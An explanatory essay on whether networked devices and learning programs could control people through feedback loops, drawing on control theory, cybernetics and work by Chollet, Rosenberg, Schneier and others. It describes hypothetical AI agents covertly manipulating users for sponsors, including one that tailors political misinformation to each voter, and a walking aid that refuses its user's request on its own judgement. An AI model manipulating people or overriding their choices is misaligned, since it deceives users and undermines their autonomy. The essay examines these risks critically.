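# Could networked devices come to control the people who wear and live among them?

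## What is the concern, and who has raised it?

Networked devices are computers built into everyday objects, clothes, rooms and vehicles and connected to other computers. Phones are the most familiar kind, and others include smart watches, earbuds, camera glasses, doorbells and internet-connected thermostats. Many of them both measure something about the people near them, such as their location, pulse or speech, and produce part of what those people see, hear and feel, such as a message, a driving route or a tap on the wrist.

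The concern is about programs that both read a person's reactions and select what reaches that person next. Such a program can try something, register the effect and try something else. If somebody has given it a target for the person's behaviour and it learns from each attempt, it might bring the person towards that target much as a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature. Most versions of the argument involve only screens, speakers and earphones, and no brain implant is necessary. Parts of the argument go back to the 1940s, and the people who have made it differ on how far such steering could go and who would do it.

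### The parts of a feedback loop

The comparison with the thermostat comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with guiding a system towards a goal by measuring what it does. In a heated house, the thermometer is the *sensor*, the part that measures something. The temperature the homeowner sets, say 20 degrees, is the *objective*, which control engineers call the reference. The thermostat is the *controller*, which compares the measurement with the objective and issues a command based on the result. The furnace is the *actuator*, the part that changes something in the world.

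Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the house is at 17. The thermostat switches the furnace on, the house warms, and near 20 degrees the thermostat switches the furnace off. If someone then opens a window and the temperature falls, the cycle starts again, even though the thermostat has no information about the window. This cycle of acting, measuring the result and adjusting the next action is a *feedback loop*, or closed loop. The controller works from the error *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the objective and *y* is the latest measurement. A household thermostat works without a model of the house, using a crude rule that turns the heat on when *e* is above zero and off otherwise.

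In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg puts a person in the place of the house. The system under control is the human user, and the controller is a conversational agent, a program that talks with the user. The sensors are microphones and cameras that pick up the user's words, tone and expression, and an "influence objective" replaces the temperature setting. The same substitution works for networked devices in general.

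| Part of the loop | Heating a house | Steering a person |
|---|---|---|
| System | The house | The person who wears the devices or lives among them |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Camera, microphone, pulse reader, location receiver |
| Objective | The temperature the homeowner sets | A purchase, a belief, an hour of attention, a daily step count |
| Controller | Thermostat | A program on the device or on a company's servers |
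| Actuator | Furnace | Screen, speaker, vibration motor, electrode |

The substitution changes the person's role. In the heated house, a person stands outside the loop and sets the objective, but in the right-hand column the person is inside the loop and somebody else may have set the objective. Unlike a house, a person can also notice the devices, make plans and switch things off.

The controller also differs from a thermostat, which can follow a fixed rule because an engineer can work out in advance what a furnace does to a room. Nobody can predict exactly which message will influence which person on a given afternoon, so a program that steers people would have to learn this by trial and error. Computer scientists call such training *reinforcement learning*. The program takes an action, receives a score and gradually shifts towards the actions that raise the score. It learns a rule that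 maps the current readings *s* to an action *a*, and training adjusts that rule to increase the expected total of the scores *g*(*s*, *a*) over time.

A closed loop around a person is not sinister in itself, but it would be worrying if its objective came from somewhere other than that person. The MIT Media Lab describes a worn device that picks up words its user articulates silently and answers by bone conduction, so that the exchange feels like talking to oneself. The lab calls the interface closed-loop, and a primary aim of the project is to help people with speech disorders. Here the loop carries the user's own request out and the answer back.

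### The argument, premise by premise

Assembled from the various people who have made it, the argument runs like this:

1. **Devices become constant companions.** People keep at least one networked device on or near them for most of the day. This is a claim about business, since it depends on what firms sell and what people buy and go on wearing.
2. **The devices measure the person's state.** They record where the person is, what the person does and says, and perhaps what the person feels. This is a claim about engineering.
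3. **The devices settle much of what reaches the person.** They select the news, the route, the reminder and the advice. That a device *can* do so is a matter of engineering; how large a share of a person's day passes through it is a matter of habit.
4. **A learning system optimises over the loop.** One program receives the measurements, chooses the outputs and improves with practice. This is a claim about AI.
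5. **The objective is not the person's own.** The score that the program raises belongs to an advertiser, an employer, a government or the maker of the device. This is a claim about business, and in some places about politics.
6. **So the system steers the person towards that objective.**

The concern depends on each premise. A system that didn't measure people would only be broadcasting, like a billboard that shows everyone the same picture and doesn't record who looked. Without learning, it would be something like an alarm clock, which rings at seven whether or not that gets anyone up. And if the objective were the person's own, the same system would be a coach. A runner who asks a watch to keep her heart rate under 150 is in a feedback loop that she has good reason to want.

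However, the conclusion does not strictly follow. A thermostat wired to a candle will measure, compare and adjust correctly all winter while the house stays cold. Similarly, a device can bring people close to its objective only if what it presents to them influences them enough. That is a claim about human psychology, and progress in sensors, sales or AI does not establish it. Influence also comes in degrees. A system that raises the chance of a purchase from 10 to 11 per cent has steered somebody in a sense, and across a hundred million customers this is worth a great deal of money, but it is far less control than a thermostat normally has over a room.

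### From predicting people to surrounding them

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, originated the idea that one theory could cover both machines and people. He named the field cybernetics, which he describes in *God and Golem, Inc* as the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), in *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, describes the wartime problem behind part of this work. To aim anti-aircraft guns, Wiener built mathematical models that extrapolated an aircraft's path from its past movements. Those movements included the pilot's quirks and habits, so predicting the aircraft also meant predicting a person. The models were meant only to predict the pilot's behavior, not to influence it.

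Wiener expected messages from people to machines, from machines to people and among machines to play an ever larger part in society, according to a passage quoted in Brain Pickings' *The Human Use of Human Beings* (2018), an essay on his book of the same name. When U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers might one day get the upper hand, he said there was a definite danger and called it "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning that people did not think hard enough about which tasks to leave to machines and which to keep.

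A version much closer to the present concern reached a wide audience through virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier's *How we need to remake the internet* (2018). Lanier credited Wiener with a thought experiment in which everyone carries a device all the time, the devices respond to what each person does, and the whole population undergoes some degree of behaviour modification. He presented this as a paraphrase, so the wording should be treated as his own.

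Wiener had no such devices. The plan for them came from Mark Weiser of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, who coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988. His 1991 paper, *The Computer for the 21st Century*, set a goal of hundreds of computers per room, so ordinary that people would stop noticing them, as they had stopped noticing the electric motors in their cars. Staff at his laboratory already wore prototype badges that broadcast their identity to receivers around the building, so that doors opened for them and telephone calls followed them. Two of his colleagues had built a public display that used the badges to change its contents to suit whoever was reading it. These prototypes already combined sensors, controllers and actuators, though in a fairly harmless form.

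Weiser also warned that networked computers in every room, all capable of sensing the people nearby, could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". He named corporate superiors and underlings, overzealous officials and marketing firms as likely abusers. One of the benefits he described shows why a marketing firm would be interested. A woman could find out from the room who designed a suit she had looked at for a long time the week before, because the computers had tracked where she and the suit had been. But Weiser treated these dangers as a privacy problem and expected cryptography to do much to solve it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, but it doesn't prevent a company that runs the system from using the data it legitimately receives to decide what the customer sees next.

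In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) argued that people were building "a world-sized robot" without realising it, from devices already on sale. A robot is usually defined as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. Phones, street sensors and thermostats gather data, programs on distant servers compute a response, and thermostats, cars and drones carry it out. This robot would always be on, and a person could switch off only small pieces of it. Schneier expected it to be mostly benign, since people were building it to serve their interests, but also to maximise profits for whoever controlled the components, enable totalitarian governments and give criminals new opportunities.

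The actuators in Schneier's account mostly act on people's surroundings. They set the temperature, deliver parcels by air and reroute cars around traffic jams. People feel the effects because they live inside the machine, but his argument doesn't require the machine to be directed at changing them.

His update of December 2023 goes a little further. In it, Schneier assigned the thinking part to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and predicted that engineers would start to connect them to sensors and actuators in 2024. His thermostat now also takes account of who is in the room, what they like and where they will probably go next, and it negotiates the price of electricity with the power company. His future factory runs on AI that orders supplies, manages its own finances and calls on human workers when something needs repair or is too specialised for the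 robots. The worker in that example has become one of the system's actuators, unlike the person whose comfort the thermostat looks after. Schneier expected only the first steps towards this full picture soon.

### Closing the loop around one person

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep-learning library Keras, describes most clearly the step from a machine that surrounds people to one that targets them. On 21 March 2018, while working at Google, he posted a Twitter thread about Facebook, which Morlock Elloi (2018) copied to the nettime mailing list the next day. Chollet wrote that Facebook can both measure everything about its users and control the information they consume. He argued that anyone with both perception and action has an AI problem in the technical sense, the kind that reinforcement learning exists to solve. The operator observes the current state of its targets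 and keeps adjusting what it feeds them until the opinions and behaviours it wanted begin to appear. On 28 March, Chollet published the essay *What Worries Me About AI*, which he summarised in one line by telling developers not to use AI to manipulate their users, but to give it to them as a means to greater agency.

Chollet's loop needs very little hardware. The sensor is the record of what people click, write and linger over, and the actuator is the news feed. The loop does not need a theory of persuasion either, because a learning system keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands why. It can also change opinions when no one is trying to. If the score is time spent on the site, the program may learn that angry posts keep people there longest, and those people's politics may shift as a side effect.

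The argument's weak point is how much control it claims is possible. In the thread, Chollet wrote of achieving "full control of the phenomenon at hand", meaning people, on the grounds that the human mind is highly vulnerable to simple patterns. The argument depends on this psychological premise, but he only asserts it there. Closing a loop gives an operator the best result that its actions allow, so if posts in a feed can only nudge people, even the most efficient learning algorithm will find the most efficient nudge and not full control.

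Chollet also singled out Facebook. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google* quotes him as saying that it was the only company with an "opaque algorithmic newsfeed" as its product, a history of large-scale experiments on mood and opinion, and an election scandal. That may be true, but these points concern Facebook's product and conduct in 2018. The structure he described fits a video site or a voice assistant equally well, including his employer's.

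Rosenberg describes the same loop in conversation rather than in the feed. VentureBeat credits him with the first functional augmented-reality system, and he runs the company Unanimous AI. He also knows the commercial side firsthand, and his main paper on the subject cites his own 2005 patent application for "conversational advertising". That paper, *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023), describes manipulation as a four-step cycle. The system influences a user, senses the user's reaction, adjusts its tactics to persuade better, and repeats, which Rosenberg says people usually call a conversation.

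A talking program gets a reaction to every sentence, whereas a feed gets one only when the user clicks. Rosenberg expected such a program to read the user's vocal inflection, facial expressions, eye movements and pupil size. During a conversation, it would look for the source of the user's resistance and respond to it. Across many conversations, it would store which approach worked on that user, such as presenting facts, appealing to emotion or playing on insecurities. His later restatement gives the example of an agent assigned to spread misinformation about a political candidate. It might use personal data to decide to speak casually and emotionally to one voter and formally to another, and then build its counter-arguments around each voter's interests, profession and political values.

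One obvious objection is that good salespeople already do all of this. Rosenberg answers that a machine can detect expressions too slight or brief for a human observer, and that it can draw on training in sales technique and psychology. This is better evidence that machines can read people well than that they can influence them, since noticing a customer flinch helps only a seller who has something more effective to say next. As evidence that a program could be cunning enough, he cites DeepNash, a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind that learned in 2022 to bluff human opponents in games of strategy. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself as often as its makers like, whereas a persuader has to practise slowly on people and often cannot tell whether they changed their minds. The 2023 paper reports no experiment of its own, though the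 later restatement cites one on debating.

In *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind*, Rosenberg (2026) extends the loop to wearable devices. He describes assistants in smart glasses, pendants and earbuds that take in what the wearer sees and hears, track where the wearer is and with whom, and offer advice unprompted. He calls such a device a prosthetic rather than a tool. Unlike a conversation with a chatbot on a website, which ends when the visitor closes the page, a conversation with a wearable assistant can continue all day. The device's sensors also take in the wearer's surroundings and companions as well as the wearer's replies. Because the voice that might promote a product has also been reminding the wearer of people's names all day, the wearer may trust it too much and fail to notice when it shifts from helping to influencing.

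In a guest post for VentureBeat the same year, he argues that the devices will spread because they will be so useful that people without them will feel at a disadvantage. This plausibly supports the premise about constant companions. His case for the premise about objectives is weaker. He says that firms could easily give wearables the objective of influencing people, and probably will, because computing devices already carry paid influence. But he also expects companies to sell these assistants for a monthly fee, and a firm funded by subscriptions has less need of sponsors. It would still want customers to keep subscribing, and an assistant that learned to make itself hard to give up would be following an objective its wearer never chose.

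### Who would be doing the controlling?

These writers agree fairly well on how the loop works but much less on who sets its objective. The answer affects both what to look for and who could stop the loop.

In Chollet's 2018 thread, the party in control is a firm that owns the sensors, the feed and the learning system and can set the score as it likes. In Rosenberg's 2023 paper, a technology platform runs the controller, but the objective comes from a third party, "such as a corporate sponsor or state actor", who pays for the result or perhaps compels it. In both cases somebody chose the objective, and an investigator with access to the company's code, contracts and internal messages could hope to find it. The investigator may not get that access if a government chose the objective. Weiser's concern was broader. He worried about anyone who got hold of the data, and listed bosses, underlings,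 officials and marketing firms.

By 2026 Rosenberg was less sure who is steering. He names the user, the AI agent and the corporation that deployed it, and suspects a blurry mixture of all three. The claim that the agent itself might steer is separate and stranger, and he does not explain how an agent would acquire an objective that neither the user nor the company had given it. One route is the by-product already mentioned, where a company asks for engagement and the program gets it in a way the company never intended and might not notice. Schneier's factory suggests another route, in which an AI directs people because its legitimate task requires some human hands.

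In 2016 Schneier thought that almost nobody would control the world-sized robot as a whole. It would have no single mind. Corporations and governments would control parts of it, ordinary people would control small parts, and its overall behaviour would come out of "millions of tiny goals" and billions of interactions. This is not control in the thermostat's sense, since there is no overall objective to compare the measurements with. Similarly, a house with fifty thermostats, each set by a different stranger, would have a temperature that nobody chose and nobody was in charge of changing. Schneier's 2023 update leans the other way. He writes that if large AI systems come to run everything, it matters a great deal who controls them, and he compares this to all the lawyers in an industry working for the same agency.

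## When does a device control a person rather than serve or influence them?

Whether somebody is in charge of such a network depends on what "control" means, and people use the word loosely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined it strictly in his 1984 book *Elbow Room*: *A* controls *B* if *A* can drive *B* into whichever of *B*'s normal states *A* wants *B* to be in. A driver controls a car because she can make it turn left, turn right, speed up or stop. A passenger who can reach only the handbrake has some power over the car but does not control it, because he cannot make it turn left.

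The word "whichever" makes Dennett's definition demanding. An alarm clock doesn't meet it, because it can wake its owner but can't put her back to sleep. The word "normal" makes the definition more lenient, so a driver can control a car even though she can't make it fly. A person's normal states include buying and not buying, staying in and going out, and voting for either party. A device that could bring about only one of each pair would not control the person in Dennett's sense, even if it never failed.

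A phone does not want anything in the ordinary sense, so the word "wants" needs some adjustment. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, separate the *entity*, which sets goals, from the *system*, which the entity uses to reach them. For most networked devices, the entity would be a company, and the system would be the device and the company's servers and programs. They would also treat an AI program as an entity if its behaviour were goal-directed enough, whether or not it was conscious.

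Dennett needed the definition for *Elbow Room*, his book on free will. In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he argued that causing something is different from controlling it, and illustrated the difference with ballistic trajectories and remote control. An archer causes the arrow's flight but cannot correct it after letting go. A drone pilot can correct the drone's flight because, Dennett explains, the pilot gets constant feedback on what each push of the joystick has done. A feed that registers every click is closer to the drone than a television advertisement, which is closer to the arrow.

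Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their definition excludes outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as a sunrise someone wished for, and lucky ones, such as a single lottery win. The same exclusions apply to devices. If a watch prompts a postman to walk 10,000 steps and his round is already longer than that, the watch made no difference. Showing that a device controls or even influences someone therefore requires knowing what the person would have done without it.

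Some social theorists doubt that this kind of control over people exists. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who watches how a system reacts, and disturbs it in ways that reliably lead where they want, controls it, though imperfectly. This seems right, but whether someone has control then depends on what counts as "reliably", which Chin and colleagues leave to the context.

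Control also comes in degrees. Stephen Kearns, a philosopher at Florida State University, uses a tightrope walker to distinguish three ways it can vary. The walker controls his body *effectively*, because he reliably makes the movements he intends, and *finely*, because those movements are small and precise. He also controls it to a large *extent*, because many different facts about his body and the rope are up to him. A device's control may be high in one of these respects and low in another.

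### Seeing a person's state and reaching it

Engineers split the problem in two. A system is *observable* if someone who sees only its inputs and outputs for a while can work out its internal state. It is *controllable* if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs will bring it to any other state in a finite time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced both ideas around 1960. For a simple system they have an exact form. Let *x* be the state, *u* the input and *y* the output, with

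*x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*).

The matrix *A* describes how the state evolves by itself, *B* how the input affects it, and *C* which parts of it appear in the output. If the state consists of *n* numbers, the system is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, so that the inputs and their after-effects together can move the state in every direction.

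A simple model might describe a person with two variables, attention to food and hunger, and a phone that can directly change only attention. If attention doesn't affect hunger, the phone can't change hunger and the system is not controllable. But if paying attention to pictures of food makes the person hungrier, the rank of the controllability matrix rises to two and the phone can change hunger through attention. So an actuator does not have to act directly on the variable its operator cares about.

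Nobody has such matrices for a real person. The test also allows inputs of any size, so even the thermostat wired to a candle passes it, whereas a real screen can only get so bright and a message can only be so moving. Still, the two ideas help to sort devices. A video doorbell observes much about who comes and goes but can change little of it. A station loudspeaker can stop a crowd without detecting that anyone is there.

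Observability also gives people a reason to guard their privacy. In the abstract of his lecture, Dennett agrees with Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. He adds that loving one's strings involves protecting them from would-be puppeteers, which requires keeping one's thinking private. In the engineers' vocabulary, such a person keeps part of the state out of *y*. Dennett does not think people must be wholly unpredictable to be free.

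A device can appear to control people without changing any of them. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) distinguishes *conforming*, which turns every other state into the desired one, from *culling*, which discards every other state. Perfect control is conforming, because the system ends in the desired state wherever it began. If nine in ten users of a fitness app exercise every week, the app may have made them do it, or the people who didn't exercise may have deleted it, and the user statistics would look the same in both cases.

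### Ashby's law

The English cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby found that every controller needs enough distinct responses to handle the situations it faces. He called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct situations or responses. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) illustrates the law with an industrial robot that installs four types of screw, and so must distinguish at least four situations and respond differently to each. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) uses the example of a motorist, who needs at least one action that leads to safety for every disturbance on the road.

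When the target is a person, the disturbances are whatever else pushes that person off course, such as a friend's advice, a headache, a rival's advertisement or a second thought. Suppose 64 equally likely situations could arise on a given afternoon, each calling for its own response, and an app has four messages to choose from. By Ashby's law, the variety left in the outcome is at least the variety of the disturbances divided by the variety of the responses, so at least 64 / 4 = 16 different outcomes remain possible. The app's owner wanted one. (If a single message works equally well in many situations, the sum is kinder to the app, because those situations then count as one.)

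A chatbot might seem to escape this limit, since it can produce more sentences than anyone could count. However, *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) adds a second requirement called requisite knowledge. For each disturbance, the controller must also know which of its actions will compensate. Measuring variety in bits, with *H* for the amount of it, one can write the full condition as

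*H*(outcome) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*A*) + *H*(*A*|*D*) − *B*,

where *D* stands for the disturbances and *A* for the controller's actions. The term *H*(*A*|*D*) is the variety in the actions that has nothing to do with the disturbances, in other words guesswork. A chatbot that picks eloquent sentences without any information about its listener has an enormous *H*(*A*) and an equally enormous *H*(*A*|*D*), and the two cancel. Ashby drew a similar conclusion himself. According to the paraphrase in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013), a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. A device that talks fluently therefore gains little over an individual unless it also senses well.

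In the formula, *B* stands for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any sensing. For example, a locked gate keeps people out of a park whatever their reasons for wanting to go in. The controller can also succeed by reducing *H*(*D*), which means making people's situations more alike. An operator with four messages, for instance, would do much better if people's afternoons fell into only eight types.

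Requisite variety is necessary for control but not sufficient. An app may have a separate message for each of the 64 situations and correctly identify which one fits, but its user may still ignore them all.

### Steering something that steers itself

Unlike rooms, people have targets of their own. A contributor to *Closed Loop*, a periodical on the theory that living things are control systems, compares controlling a hammer with controlling a family. A hammer has no needs or wants, so it never comes into conflict with the person swinging it. Someone who tries to control a spouse or child in the same way invites conflict, because the other person is also correcting deviations, but from a different target.

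But a creature's own targets can also be used to control it. In *Behavioral Control*, a computer demonstration from Mindreadings, a sheepdog steers a stray sheep. The sheep tries to keep a certain visual distance between the dog and a shoot of grass. When the dog moves, that distance changes and the sheep walks to restore it, so the dog can bring the sheep to a chosen spot. The sheep's preferred distance drifts over time, and the dog has to allow for that.

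A watch that shows 9,600 steps at ten in the evening can get a wearer who likes round numbers to walk another 400. It doesn't force the wearer, who supplies the effort. This method takes little effort from the operator, but it works only through what the wearer already cares about, so the same display would have no such effect on someone indifferent to round numbers.

### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

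How reliably someone gets a result is separate from how they treat the other person in getting it. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) start with two ways of influencing a decision, changing the options and changing how the person understands them. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to stay late. If she offers overtime pay, or points out that summer shoppers come in the evening and bring commissions, she *persuades* the team, because she appeals openly to their own ends and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she *coerces* them by removing every acceptable alternative, but they still know what is going on and why they stayed.

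They define *manipulation* as hidden influence on another person's decision-making, and write that it leaves people feeling played, whereas coercion leaves them feeling used. They describe manipulation as "taking hold of the controls", but concede that it rarely replaces the victim's own judgement altogether.

Secretly influencing someone can be manipulation even when the intentions are good. Suppose your friends know that you plan an evening of drinking that you think is unwise. They arrange for you to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober without learning of the plan. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though you would endorse the result. If your friends had openly waved martinis in front of you, they would only have been tempting you. By this standard, a health app that secretly rearranged a user's news to keep him off cigarettes would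 be manipulating him.

Other philosophers deny that manipulation must be hidden. Anne Barnhill, for example, counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that the victim of an open attempt either cannot resist, and so is coerced, or can resist but gives in to a bad reason. This division may be too simple for devices. A person may know that a video site starts the next episode to keep her there, and still watch until two every night. Neither description fits her very well.

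The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises another difficulty, which is how much people must know about an influence for it not to count as hidden. Must a government that prints gruesome pictures on cigarette packets also explain the psychology behind them? Susser and colleagues think not, since anyone can guess roughly who put the pictures there and why. But if it emerged that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to drive smokers towards drink, the influence would have been hidden. By the same test, the owner of a talking assistant need not understand the program, but she should be right about whose interests its advice serves.

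Susser and colleagues apply the same approach to nudges, Richard Thaler and Sunstein's term for features of a setting that predictably alter behaviour without forbidding anything or changing economic incentives much. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, so a nutrition label isn't manipulative. They say Uber was clearly manipulative when its maps for drivers mixed current demand with predicted demand, but they are less certain about the automatic queuing of the next ride. Uber's app might also try to keep a driver working by telling him, as he logged off, that he was $10 short of earning $330.

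Hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition in *Online Manipulation*. Exploiting weaknesses and targeting individuals are the means, and better targeting makes matters worse. The same scholars build both into their definition of online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). (Lawmakers have drawn the boundary in other places again.)

Either control or manipulation can therefore occur without the other. A gunman controls his victim's movements for some minutes without hiding anything. A secretly targeted advertisement that sways one reader in a thousand manipulates that reader but controls nobody. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden, which excludes some effects of learning systems. If a feed drifts towards angry posts without anyone at the company noticing, it exploits a weakness in its users without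 their seeing it, but it doesn't meet this definition, so an investigator who looked only for manipulators would miss it.

### One person prompted twenty times, and a million prompted once

Two small calculations show how far weak influence can add up. In the first, a device tries to get one person to book a dental appointment. Each prompt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the device detects failure and tries again. If the tries are independent, all twenty fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so at least one succeeds with probability

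1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

A prompt that usually fails has become a campaign that usually works, and 44 tries would raise the figure to 99 per cent.

Real prompts are seldom independent, because people tire of them, which psychologists call habituation. Suppose each failure halves the chance of the next try, so that the chances run 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. Then the probability of at least one success in twenty tries is

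1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …) ≈ 19 per cent.

The first five of the twenty prompts supply about 18 of those 19 points. More prompts could never raise the total above 20 per cent, because the individual chances sum to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2.

Repeated prompts can also fail because some people will never respond. If one person in ten books an appointment at the first prompt and the other nine never will, the first prompt again succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but the total is still 10 per cent after twenty prompts. A company that had measured only the response to a first prompt could not tell whether twenty prompts would bring the total to 88, 19 or 10 per cent.

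Detecting failure does not by itself raise the odds of success, since a device that sent all twenty independent prompts without checking the results would also reach 88 per cent. Feedback lets the device stop once the appointment is in the diary, which spares the person some annoyance. It also lets a learning program change its approach after each failure, and that can raise the odds. The 88 per cent is the chance of succeeding *at least once*, which is enough for a purchase or a signature but not for keeping somebody calm or off cigarettes every day.

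In the second calculation, a prompt raises the chance that a person picks option *X* from 50 to 55 per cent. Such a prompt barely controls any one person. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the prompt, and an observer who sees only her choice has to guess whether she got it. He would be right 52.5 per cent of the time with the best strategy, compared with 50 per cent if he guessed blindly.

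If a million people choose independently without the prompt, about 500,000 pick *X*, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500. With the prompt, the expected total rises by 50,000 to 550,000, a shift of 100 standard deviations. The observer who could hardly tell anything about one person can therefore detect the prompt's effect on the crowd with practical certainty.

This result, like the 88 per cent, assumes that choices are independent. But people watch the same news and copy their friends, so many of their choices shift together. If these shared influences typically moved the overall share by two percentage points either way, the total would vary by about 20,000 and the prompt's effect would be only 2.5 standard deviations. The prompt would still produce 50,000 extra choices, but the company and anyone investigating it would find the effect much harder to detect.

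This is *population steering*: shifting how many people in a large group do something without determining what any one of them does. In Kearns's terms, it can be effective and fine while its extent is small. By prompting 460,000 of the million, the operator can aim for a total of 523,000 and expect to land within a thousand or so, but it cannot reach 700,000 with this prompt. A range of five points is modest for most purposes, but it is enough to decide an election that stands at 50–50. The operator also doesn't need to know much about any individual. According to *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014), a regulator that can respond on a large scale can counter large-scale changes with a coarse description of its surroundings, and here an average is enough.

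### What sets these devices apart

In the older picture of computing, the user commands and the computer responds. Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, call this the controller-responder model and argue that it often no longer holds, since computers now also act on users, some by sending current through their muscles. In his guest post for VentureBeat, Rosenberg similarly distinguishes a tool, which takes a person's input and produces an amplified output, from a mental prosthetic, which forms a loop around the person by taking in what they do and producing output that can immediately influence their thinking.

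Rosenberg distinguishes tools from prosthetics by the direction in which information flows, whatever people call the object. Spectacles are a prosthetic in everyday speech but a tool by his test. A map app is both, because it takes a destination as a tool would, then tracks the driver and issues the next instruction as a prosthetic would. The test can show that a device and its user form a feedback loop, but not how strong the loop is or whom it serves.

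Mueller and colleagues describe control in finer detail, using four dimensions. *Agency* is the degree to which the user has control or feels in control. *Directness* is whether the control is explicit or implicit. *Initiation* is who starts a change in control, and *transparency* is whether the control is visible. The dimensions came out of a five-day workshop of 24 specialists, so they are a vocabulary for designers, not a tested scale. The workshop focused on machines that act on the body, but the vocabulary also suits screens and voices. The table adds the question of who sets the objective.

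| Device | Agency | Directness | Initiation | Transparency | Who sets the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | The user's throughout | None, as it acts on the nail | User | Full | User |
| Map app | High, as the driver can ignore a turn | Explicit instructions | Driver starts, app reroutes | Route visible, reasons mostly not | Driver picks the destination, the company the routing rule |
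| Social feed | The user scrolls but does not choose what comes next | Implicit, through selection and order | User opens it, or a notification calls her back | Low | Company and advertisers |
| Pacemaker | None over a paced heartbeat | Explicit, by electric pulse | Device | Patient is aware of it but may not feel it | Doctor, with the patient's consent |
| Smart glasses that speak unasked | The wearer can ignore them or take them off | Explicit advice, implicit choice of topic | Device | Words audible, motive perhaps not | Wearer, maker or sponsor |

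The pacemaker does worst on agency and initiation, yet hardly anyone thinks of it as a threat to freedom. This is partly because it controls only an organ. It monitors the heart and steps in when the beat is too slow, but it cannot make the patient vote, buy or stay at home, and it gives her a longer life to live as she likes. It is also partly because she wants what the pacemaker is for.

A device can control something about a person and serve that person at the same time. Mueller and colleagues describe a treadmill that reads the runner's heart rate and changes speed to hold it at the required level. If the runner's insurer chose that level instead of the runner, and raised his premium when he stepped off early, the treadmill might feel the same, announce its speed changes as clearly and follow the same rule. The last column is necessary because the arrangement would still be entirely different.

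They also give a case where two objectives conflict. A user asks for help from a walking aid that moves his legs, but the system's assessment is that he should walk unaided because he is overweight. Either helping or refusing could be defended as serving him. A device designed always to obey keeps the old model of command and response, while one designed to refuse replaces his view of what is good for him with its maker's.

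Of the five devices, the hammer only serves. The map app mostly serves, and it can get the driver to turn left only while she wants to reach the destination. The feed influences each user a little but may steer users as a group a good deal. The glasses are hardest to place. Like the feed, they have an uncertain objective, but they also start the exchange and can sense whether the wearer followed their advice. In Ashby's terms, they could combine a large stock of responses with some knowledge of which one fits the moment. Whether this amounts to control depends on how much their advice changes the wearer's behaviour, which nobody can tell from the design.

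Chin and colleagues point out that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If five devices from five companies each interrupt someone twenty times a day, she may fail to finish what she sat down to do, even if none of the devices brings her near its own objective.

### Salespeople, spouses and television

The objection that good salespeople already do all this can also be made with other familiar influences. A spouse may have had twenty years to learn which remarks work, and television reaches millions of homes at once. If none of these counts as control, a talking pair of glasses may be just another influence.

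Each of these influences is limited in some way. Traditional television has no sensor, so the programme doesn't change if the viewer weeps or falls asleep. A salesman has a complete feedback loop, but only until the customer leaves the shop. A spouse is a constant companion who observes closely and learns, and is probably the most powerful of the three. But spouses steer each other, and neither can test a remark on a million people first. A company with a networked assistant could combine the salesman's feedback loop, the spouse's long acquaintance and television's reach.

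In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) go further and shift attention from persuaders such as salesmen, who take up part of a person's day, to the surroundings in which the person spends all of it. They study techno-social engineering, the ways people use technology and social arrangements to engineer themselves and each other. They argue that it is now unprecedented in scale and scope, and that it spreads as people embed networked sensors in public and private spaces, devices, clothing and themselves.

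Frischmann and Selinger use the example of the journalist Farhad Manjoo, who wrote that Amazon's Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, was on its way to becoming his household's brain, "a kind of butler in the sky". They reply that the butler also trains the master. In their view, Manjoo gets used to thinking and acting together with the device by asking it for the weather, music and shopping, and its human name and voice incline people to bond with it. This is one man's account of his own home, and it shows dependence more clearly than control, because nothing in it indicates that Amazon could make Manjoo do whatever it liked.

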